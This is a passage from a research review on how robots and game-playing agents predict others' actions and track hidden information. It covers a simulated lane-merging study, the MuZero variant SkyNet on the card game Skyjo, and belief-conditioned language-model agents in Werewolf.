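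The task took place on a simulated three-lane road. Trucks blocked the middle and right lanes ahead of the robot's car, and another driver was coming up from behind. The robot did best by moving into the left lane in front of the driver, who would slow down to make room. If it did not predict that the driver would react, it waited for them to pass and lost time.

The main alternative was a *black-box* predictor, a neural network that learned to predict the driver's actions from recent movements and the robot's plan. Both predictors started with recordings of someone driving alone. The goal-based robot merged in front of the driver from the beginning because its reward function already included avoiding collisions. The black-box robot waited because its predictor's data included no reactions to other cars.

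The kind of additional data then mattered more than the amount:

- With recordings of a robot car driving at constant speed near the driver, the goal-based robot improved further. The black-box robot did not learn to merge, because these recordings showed only mild reactions.
- When the black-box robot collected its own data, it still did not learn. It never tried to merge, so it never saw the driver make room.
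- When Swamy and colleagues added recordings of a robot that already knew the best way to merge, the black-box robot caught up, but it needed about ten times as much data as the goal-based one.

A third method learned the robot's actions by trial and error, without predicting the driver. It needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

These results favoured the goal-based predictor because the simulated driver's behaviour matched its assumptions exactly. Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in ways that broke those assumptions. The change closest to a false belief was an obstructed view, in which the driver could not see cars in their blind spots and so acted as if those cars were not there. Other drivers planned only one step ahead, had slower cars or tried to stay in front of the robot.

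The goal-based robot still did better at first. With enough data, the black-box robot matched it in most cases but did not overtake it. When Swamy and colleagues trained both predictors on the original driver and then tested them on the driver with the obstructed view, the goal-based robot again did better. Neither predictor represented what the driver could see, so the test does not measure how much a model of the blind spots would have helped.

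Some of this robustness was luck. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that the driver who tried to stay in front would slow down a lot, so the robot merged. Merging brought more reward over the whole journey than the robot's planner could calculate, because it planned only a short way ahead. Swamy and colleagues had previously tried a task in which the robot approached a driver from behind to make them change lanes, but dropped it because almost any wrong prediction led to the right plan. They expect black-box predictors to perform better in general if they have enough data of the right kind. All the drivers were simulated, so the study does not show how much data would be enough for real people.

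### Training a planner to keep track of hidden facts

A learned planner may store information about hidden facts without anyone designing a belief state for it. In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) tested whether extra training signals encourage this. Haile started with MuZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2019 that learns its own model of a game and uses it to search for good moves. MuZero compresses its observations into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and plans with that.

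SkyNet adds two predictions to the training, which player will win and how the players will rank:

L = L_MuZero + α · L_winner + β · L_rank

L is the total error that the network is trained to reduce, and α and β set how much the new predictions count. SkyNet also specifies which player's point of view the network should use to evaluate the game. SkyNet does not maintain a probability for each hidden card.

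Haile tested the two programs on Skyjo, a card game in which each player has 12 cards, most of them face down at first, and the lowest total wins. The programs played 1,000 games against each other at each of several points in training.

| Training rounds completed | Games SkyNet won |
|---|---|
| 125 | 36.0% |
| 250 | 42.2% |
| 500 | 66.8% |
| 750 | 74.2% |
| 1,000 | 75.3% |

A test after 250 rounds would have led to the opposite conclusion from a test after 500. The extra predictions probably competed with the main task early on, when there was little data. In earlier attempts with an eighth as many practice games per round, both programs were unstable, SkyNet more so.

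Haile used a simple linear formula to estimate hidden quantities from the latent states. For the standard program, the estimates of the face-down cards' total value were less accurate than always guessing the average. For SkyNet, they explained about 8% of the variation in a player's own hidden total and 17% in the opponent's. SkyNet had therefore formed a faint record of the hidden cards. The standard program had not formed a simple one on its own, although the test could have missed a more complicated one.

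The comparison does not isolate this faint record as the cause of SkyNet's success, because Haile did not train one version with only the new predictions and another with only the point-of-view information. Haile did switch off the point-of-view information in the finished program, and the full program won 81% of games against this version after 1,000 rounds. But a network that has learned to rely on an input usually plays worse without it, whether or not it could have learned to play well without that input.

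The two programs trained on the same number of games with networks of similar size, but SkyNet got more training examples from each game because it could learn from every player's point of view. The comparison also appears to involve a single training run of each program, so luck in training could have affected the result, although the 1,000 games per test rule out luck in the cards.

### Giving language-model agents a list of suspects

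SkyNet's training signals shape numbers that people cannot easily read. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead kept explicit beliefs outside the AI model and added a summary of them to its instructions. Nine agents, all running on the same DeepSeek language model, played Werewolf. Three were secretly werewolves, and the other six, the good side, tried to identify them and vote them out. One of the six was a witch who could poison another player.

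A separate program keeps each agent's probabilities for the other players' roles and changes them after events such as votes and accusations:

logit(new probability) = logit(old probability) + w · d · c

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The designers choose w, the strength of that type of evidence, and d, the direction in which it points. The last factor, c, is how credible the agent finds the source. A villager starts by giving each of the eight other players a 3/8 probability of being a werewolf. If an accusation has w = 1.5 and d = 1, and the villager finds the accuser half credible (c = 0.5), the probability that the accused is a werewolf rises from 0.375 to about 0.56. The update resembles Bayes' rule but doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities.

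Gao and colleagues ran 1,080 games under different conditions, including these:

| Who received the belief summary | Games | Games the good side won |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% |
| The good side only | 150 | 25.3% |
| The werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% |
| Everyone, with many games running at once | 100 | 30.0% |

The main comparison is between games where every player had the summary and games where none did, played from the same 200 random starting points. The good side won only with the summary from 58 starting points and only without it from 21, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The witch was also more careful when everyone had the summary, using her poison in 11 games instead of 29. She poisoned a member of her own side 4 times instead of 22, and a werewolf 7 times in both conditions.

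It is much less clear that accurate beliefs caused the improvement. The agents chose the summary's top suspect only about 21% of the time. The good side also won six percentage points more games when only its opponents received the summary than when only its own members did, which is odd if the summary works by helping its readers find werewolves. That difference could be chance, since it is only slightly larger than its standard error. But giving the summary only to the good side did not clearly help it either. It won 25.3% of games that way and 20.5% with no summary at all.

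Another problem is that the baseline agents, which lacked the summary, still received instructions written for agents that have it, with the beliefs themselves left out. Those instructions may have made them play worse than agents with instructions designed for playing without beliefs. Results also varied when a condition was repeated. The last row of the table repeats the condition in which everyone has the summary, and the good side won 30% of games instead of 39%, although there were no technical failures.

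Gao and colleagues also tried telling the agents more forcefully to follow their top suspect. In 80 games per condition, agreement with the summary rose only from 25% to 28%, and the good side's win rate fell from 41% to 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that the top suspect is often barely more suspicious than the next, so insisting on it makes the agents too confident in a weak guess.

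A planner that uses a language model to predict a person's actions could face a similar gap. Even if the model's instructions correctly state that Anna thinks the mug is on the left, the model might not use that belief when it predicts which cupboard she will open. The designer would have to test the predicted action separately from the stated belief.

SkyNet and the Werewolf agents track hidden facts about a game, which corresponds to the planner's own belief state. Neither separately models what another player believes. They show that tracking hidden facts can be associated with better play, but they provide only indirect evidence about modelling people's beliefs.

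### The comparison with equal data and computation

Across these studies, more accurate predictions did not reliably come with better results. Yu and colleagues' belief agent helped people although its model barely matched their individual guesses, and Swamy and colleagues' robot performed better because of a wrong prediction. Experiments therefore need to measure both how well a model predicts people and how well the planner performs with it.

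None of the studies compared an explicit belief model with a history-dependent policy given the same data and computing time. Yu and colleagues came close, but they would have needed a fourth agent whose simulated partner was a network with access to past moves. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft study had networks of this kind but no explicit belief model. Zhu and colleagues gave their maze assistant an explicit model of memory but did not report how much it improved users' success.

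Researchers could run such an experiment in a kitchen, recording many people as they look for objects. Some of these people would have seen an object move, heard a noise or received a message from a robot. The researchers would use the same recordings to train a network with memory and to fit an explicit belief model. They would count the time spent solving for people's Q-values as part of the belief model's computation. A robot would then use each model to help new people, some of whom would have false beliefs about where things are.

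The experiment would have to vary the amount of data, because SkyNet's results show that a single stopping point can mislead. The tests would also need some observations absent from the recordings, such as glass cupboard doors or a new kind of message. An accurate belief model should have its largest advantage when recordings are scarce or the observation is new. If the model's assumptions about people are wrong, the network could do better on familiar observations, because it can learn what people do.
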